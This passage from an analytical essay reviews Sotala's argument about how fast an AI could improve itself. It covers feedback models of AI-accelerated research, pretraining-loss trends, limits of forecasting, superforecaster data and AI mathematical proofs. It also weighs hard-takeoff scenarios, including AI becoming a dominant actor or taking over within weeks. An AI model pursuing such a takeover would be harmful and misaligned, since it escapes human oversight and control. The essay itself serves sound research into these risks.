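4. The actual figure since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%.

The product is then about 0.59, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. That is a substantial boost, but because each gain is smaller than the last, the series doesn't lead to the explosion Good argued for.

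The estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite tenfold yearly progress in algorithms across all of training. If that replaces the threefold figure and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and their 9% is enough. They also think the feedback is getting stronger.

The evidence on how much AI helps researchers is no firmer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to using agents that write entire files. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain range from 1.4-fold to about fourfold. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons that if half of the work isn't coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount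 of that other work, even instant coding can only double output. He takes the eightfold rise to mean that the limit wasn't so strict, but notes that some of the extra code may just test ideas that weren't worth testing before.

Agents may also run out of easy work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. Progress could speed up and then fade unless the agents learn to solve harder problems. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can only double its speed. It is still unclear whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the process. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to test how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but the results were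 inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the feedback model conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion will happen, but his argument doesn't show that the feedback must stay weak. Rising difficulty is one factor in the product, and the others could outweigh it for a while.

### Has progress sped up?

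OpenAI's models have recently begun to improve much faster by one measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly the model does so. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

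That is what we would expect if AI were speeding up AI research, but there are more ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. The data fit this fairly well. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and any catching up after such a plateau would look steep. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model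 capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Anthropic's models also began improving faster in late 2025. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason and before coding agents were very useful. Anthropic may simply have taken the same step later. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

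Speed alone wouldn't settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which progress can be fast without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate.

Even self-sustaining acceleration need not produce a hard takeoff. Suppose that algorithms are tripling in efficiency each year, that researchers and chips then stay fixed, and that each 1% gain in efficiency raises the absolute rate of improvement by 1.1%. The next tenfold gain takes almost two years, and by the end of it efficiency is quadrupling each year. If each 1% gain raises the rate by 2% instead, the model has efficiency becoming infinite within 11 months, though some bottleneck would intervene first.

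In 2012, Sotala called the possibility of a hard takeoff "definitely real" but suspected that it had received disproportionate attention compared with the slower dangers. In the slower case here, people would have time to respond, but for most of the two years they would see progress only slightly faster than they were used to.

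## How well AI could predict, and how quickly it could learn

An AI that kept improving itself might still gain little from its intelligence if the world is too unpredictable to exploit. The AI researchers Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence have made this objection, and Sotala wrote his 2017 paper largely to answer it. Lawrence argues that errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps.

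Weather is the standard example. Forecasters can take only so many measurements of the atmosphere, and small errors in them grow. If the error doubles every two days, measurements twice as precise extend the forecast by just two days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by about 20. If politics and business work the same way, even a vastly more intelligent mind might see only slightly further ahead than people do.

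Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but argues that humans may be far from reaching them and that AI might overtake humans quickly. A mind can also do well without planning everything in advance. A chess expert can't calculate a win from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to whatever happens. Similarly, it may be impossible to foresee a shock like the September 11 attacks, but much easier to predict how governments will respond to one.

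This answers the claim that intelligence is useless in an unpredictable world. Intelligence is more useful in some fields than in others, and Sotala uses research on human experts to examine how its usefulness varies.

### How experts predict

Experts rely on mental representations, learned structures they use to judge what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot for a small fire, and too quiet for such a hot one. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Sotala's explanation is that he automatically compared the fire with other kitchen fires he had known.

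In unfamiliar situations, experts also simulate what might happen. Klein found that people's simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory can't hold more. One economist forecast fairly accurately how Poland would adapt to a market economy, using inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. But unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was too cautious to close many unproductive plants.

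Sotala suggests that an AI could add the government's caution to its model, along with many other variables, and correct the model whenever a forecast failed. Computer models with tens of thousands of variables already exist, though he admits that combining different kinds of model flexibly would take much more computing power. Adding variables can make forecasts worse when there is too little data to estimate each one's effect.

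Expertise also requires feedback. The researcher James Shanteau listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and stock brokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out.

Finally, a field needs validity, meaning that observable cues are reliably linked to later events or to the results of actions. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman rate the validity of medicine and firefighting as fairly high, and that of long-term political forecasts as close to zero. Poker is valid despite its uncertainty, because good play improves a player's chances of winning.

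No mind can learn a pattern that doesn't exist, but Sotala argues that how predictable something is depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory. He thinks the behavior of individuals could become more predictable too, since software can already use people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly better than their friends can.

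In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Weather forecasts improved because people gained theories and instruments, while their brains stayed the same. An AI could perhaps work out a theory by thinking, but somebody would still have to build the instruments.

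### The forecasting tournament

Sotala's main evidence that better thinking leads to better predictions comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, which included 199 questions. After the first year, the organizers named the top 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams.

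The project measured accuracy by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is:

Brier score = (probability of yes − Y)² + (probability of no − N)²

If the event happens, Y is 1 and N is 0, and if it doesn't, Y is 0 and N is 1. One superforecaster considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014, and answered "Feels no-ish, 80%". It didn't agree, so this forecast scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it had agreed, the score would have been 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

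In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone who is always equally confident, and right as often as they expect, would get these scores by being right about 85% and 75% of the time, respectively. Superforecasters were also more accurate when predicting 300 days ahead than the others were when predicting 100 days ahead. Superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, so Sotala infers that modest improvements in thinking could greatly improve prediction.

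Some of the first-year gap may be luck, because the organizers chose the superforecasters for their scores that year. The second year is a fairer test, and the superforecasters stayed well ahead. But Sotala's figure for that year is misleading. He writes that they had improved their score to 0.07 by the end of it. In the results that Mellers and colleagues report, 0.07 is the superforecasters' average for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed:

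| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Regular teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Everyone's forecasts get better as a question nears its end. Even the untrained individuals improved by 0.20 between the first week and the last. So the superforecasters' fall from 0.25 to 0.07 doesn't mean that they became more than three times as accurate in a year. They did forecast better than the other groups, though. Even their first-week forecasts were better than the ones trained teams made in the middle weeks.

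The cause of the lead is less clear. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, so part of their lead may have come from repeatedly checking the news. A digital mind could also benefit from this, since it could update thousands of forecasts every hour without getting bored. But a lead gained this way is weaker evidence that larger mental simulations would help.

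Sotala also expects an AI to benefit from following several lines of research at once and sharing everything it finds. He notes that teams did better than individuals, by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year. He gives a range of 0.02 to 0.08 for the second year, but this matches the first-week scores. Teams were ahead by 0.08 to 0.10 in the last week, so his case is slightly stronger than he realized. However, team members bring different knowledge and make different mistakes, while the forecasting errors of language models are strongly correlated. Parallel lines of research in one AI would probably help it gather facts more than correct its judgment.

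Sotala repeats the well-known claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, but warns that there is little evidence for it. The claim comes from a newspaper column by David Ignatius, in which an unnamed participant in the forecasting project put the difference at about 30%. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied the claim, though Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, believes it.

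Nobody knows how much better than the best people an AI could predict. Mellers and colleagues write that nobody knows how close forecasters already are to the limit. One of their questions, from September 2011, was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. It is hard to see what a superintelligence could have noticed in September that would have let it predict the stabbing.

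The tournament does support Sotala's point about feedback. Professionals in political forecasting seldom learn whether they were right, and people became good at it once someone scored their predictions. An AI could have its predictions scored on many more questions, but it would still have to wait for the events to happen.

### Could AI learn faster than people?

Some people learn faster than others from the same experience. Child prodigies tend to have exceptional working memories, and children who can already read music learn a new instrument faster, perhaps because the notation no longer takes up their attention. Sotala suggests that an AI with a large working memory could learn complicated skills all at once, while people have to practice one part at a time.

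Sotala notes that giving a simulated brain more computer memory wouldn't enlarge its working memory, which may depend on how well a mind separates relevant information from irrelevant. For example, a language model with a context of 128,000 tokens can process almost 100,000 words at once but still fail to use the relevant sentence. Improving working memory is therefore partly a software problem, and how quickly it can be solved depends on algorithmic progress.

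Sotala also asks whether extra intelligence stops being useful near the human level. He cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people for decades. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter and about 1% of the general population. In the highest quarter, 3% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% in the lowest.

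These figures are some evidence that ability keeps helping near the top of the human range. But they measure success, and a small advantage can decide who gets a scarce job, so the large gap in tenure doesn't mean that anyone learned seven times as fast.

The better argument is biological. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy that a body can spare, and their neurons are slow and unreliable. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level that human biology allows.

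I see no good objection to this argument as a claim about how capable AI could become. But we can't infer from the room above the human level how long AI would take to get there. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew far below the speed that physics allows, yet engineers took another 44 years to break the sound barrier.

### Does learning require the outside world?

Bill Hibbard, another critic Sotala discusses, argues that knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which takes time however fast a mind thinks. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more formal version of the argument. He considers a mind that predicts by Bayesian inference, which means that it starts with some probability for each hypothesis and updates it as data arrive. Such a mind can improve in four ways:

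1. It can calculate more accurately what the data imply, but never better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start from better assumptions, but without data it has no way to know which are better.
4. It can get better data, but only from outside itself.

For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the probability that it is biased is 55%. A superintelligence that knew nothing else about the coin would get the same answer, and it would need more tosses, not more thought, to improve on it. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability is 88%.

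Benthall concludes that a mind can't greatly improve its predictions by rewriting itself, so concern about AI should shift towards who has access to data. He concedes that the argument isn't decisive, although he subtitled the paper as a refutation of Bostrom. The argument works best for a mind that already makes nearly perfect use of its data, and people probably fall far short of that on hard questions. A doctor who has read a thousand relevant papers has still missed most of what they jointly imply, and a better mind could find it without new experiments.

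Sotala replies to Hibbard that much of the necessary feedback already exists in records. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move and look it up. An AI could do the same with online videos, forums and email lists, predicting what people will say next and checking. It would need time to download and process the material, but wouldn't have to wait for anyone to reply.

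This is close to how developers now train language models, and it has taught them a great deal about people. But an AI with unusual plans would need to know how people would respond to an offer that nobody has made before, and records of how people responded to past actions can't show that. If a real test takes a month, an AI gets only 12 rounds of feedback a year. Even if it ran a thousand tests in each round, it couldn't use the results until the month was over.

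### Mathematics as a test

Sotala expected that AI could master mathematics and software security with little outside interaction, but that physics would probably require new experiments. He observed that the theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. A neural network trained on worked proofs might supply the missing intuition, and the combined system might eventually surpass human mathematicians.

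That is a good description of what happened in 2026. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom's of the classification of finite simple groups followed proofs that people had already found, so they are only a partial test. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much better test. Mowshowitz describes its proof in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

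So AI could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without physical experiments. Benthall's limit on data hardly matters here, because the axioms already determine what follows from them and only the reasoning is missing. The computer check also gives fast, unambiguous feedback, which Sotala's model of expertise calls for. AI still relied on centuries of recorded mathematics and, in this case, on a human guide.

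The proof is weaker evidence about speed. It came nine years after Sotala's paper, and developers spent those years training successive generations of models on more and more chips. The proof also doesn't show that AI will soon forecast politics equally well, since nobody can check a political forecast in Lean.

### Learning from little data

Sotala thought that an AI might absorb vast datasets and also learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". Only the first of these predictions has clearly come true. Developers train leading language models on trillions of words, while a person who read 380 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 4 billion in 60 years.

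An example in the 2016 preprint shows how easily learning speed can be confused with learning efficiency. Sotala estimated that the Go program AlphaGo had trained for about a year in total, while its opponent Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995. He called this a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed. But AlphaGo could play against itself around the clock. Someone who studies ten games a day for 20 years sees 73,000 games, a number that a program playing 10,000 one-hour games at once passes in less than eight hours. The program learns faster in calendar time even if it learns far less from each game. Sotala removed the passage from the revised paper.

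In fields where practice is easy to get, such as Go or mathematics, the calendar time an AI takes to learn matters more for a takeoff than the number of examples it needs. Learning from few examples matters more in fields such as medicine or diplomacy, where examples are hard to get.

Language models do learn quickly in one respect, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. In Benthall's terms, its earlier training has given it good starting assumptions, so it needs little new data. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new task, which makes a fair comparison difficult. But the few examples are enough only because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and an AI entering a truly unfamiliar field would have less to build on.

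### From "days or weeks" to "very fast"

Sotala first wrote the paper in September 2016, and he made much stronger claims about speed in the early preprint than in the version he revised after peer review. The preprint's abstract includes two claims that are absent from the revised abstract. He considered it plausible that AI systems could become "major or even dominant actors" within days or weeks, and he wrote that there is no nontrivial lower bound on the time AI might need to reach a superhuman level.

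The revision also drops the claim that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully cap AI's capabilities. Sotala concludes that how fast an AI could improve depends on progress in hardware and algorithms. Sotala still thinks improvement could be very fast if, after reaching roughly human level, the AI mainly needed larger simulations and more parallel lines of thought rather than new ideas.

Both versions rely on mostly the same evidence, which fits the revised conclusion better. Without a lower bound, nobody knows how to rule out a takeover within weeks, but that isn't a reason to expect one. None of the research on firefighters, forecasters or gifted children measures how long an AI would take to improve.

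This depends on whether scaling is enough, and Sotala has since expressed doubts that it is. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, he took language models' reasoning mistakes as a sign that something important was missing. By the standard of his 2017 paper, that points to a slower path, unless the breakthrough arrives suddenly and developers can immediately apply it to their existing large models and computer clusters. But the models he was writing about came before the proofs of 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what today's models lack.
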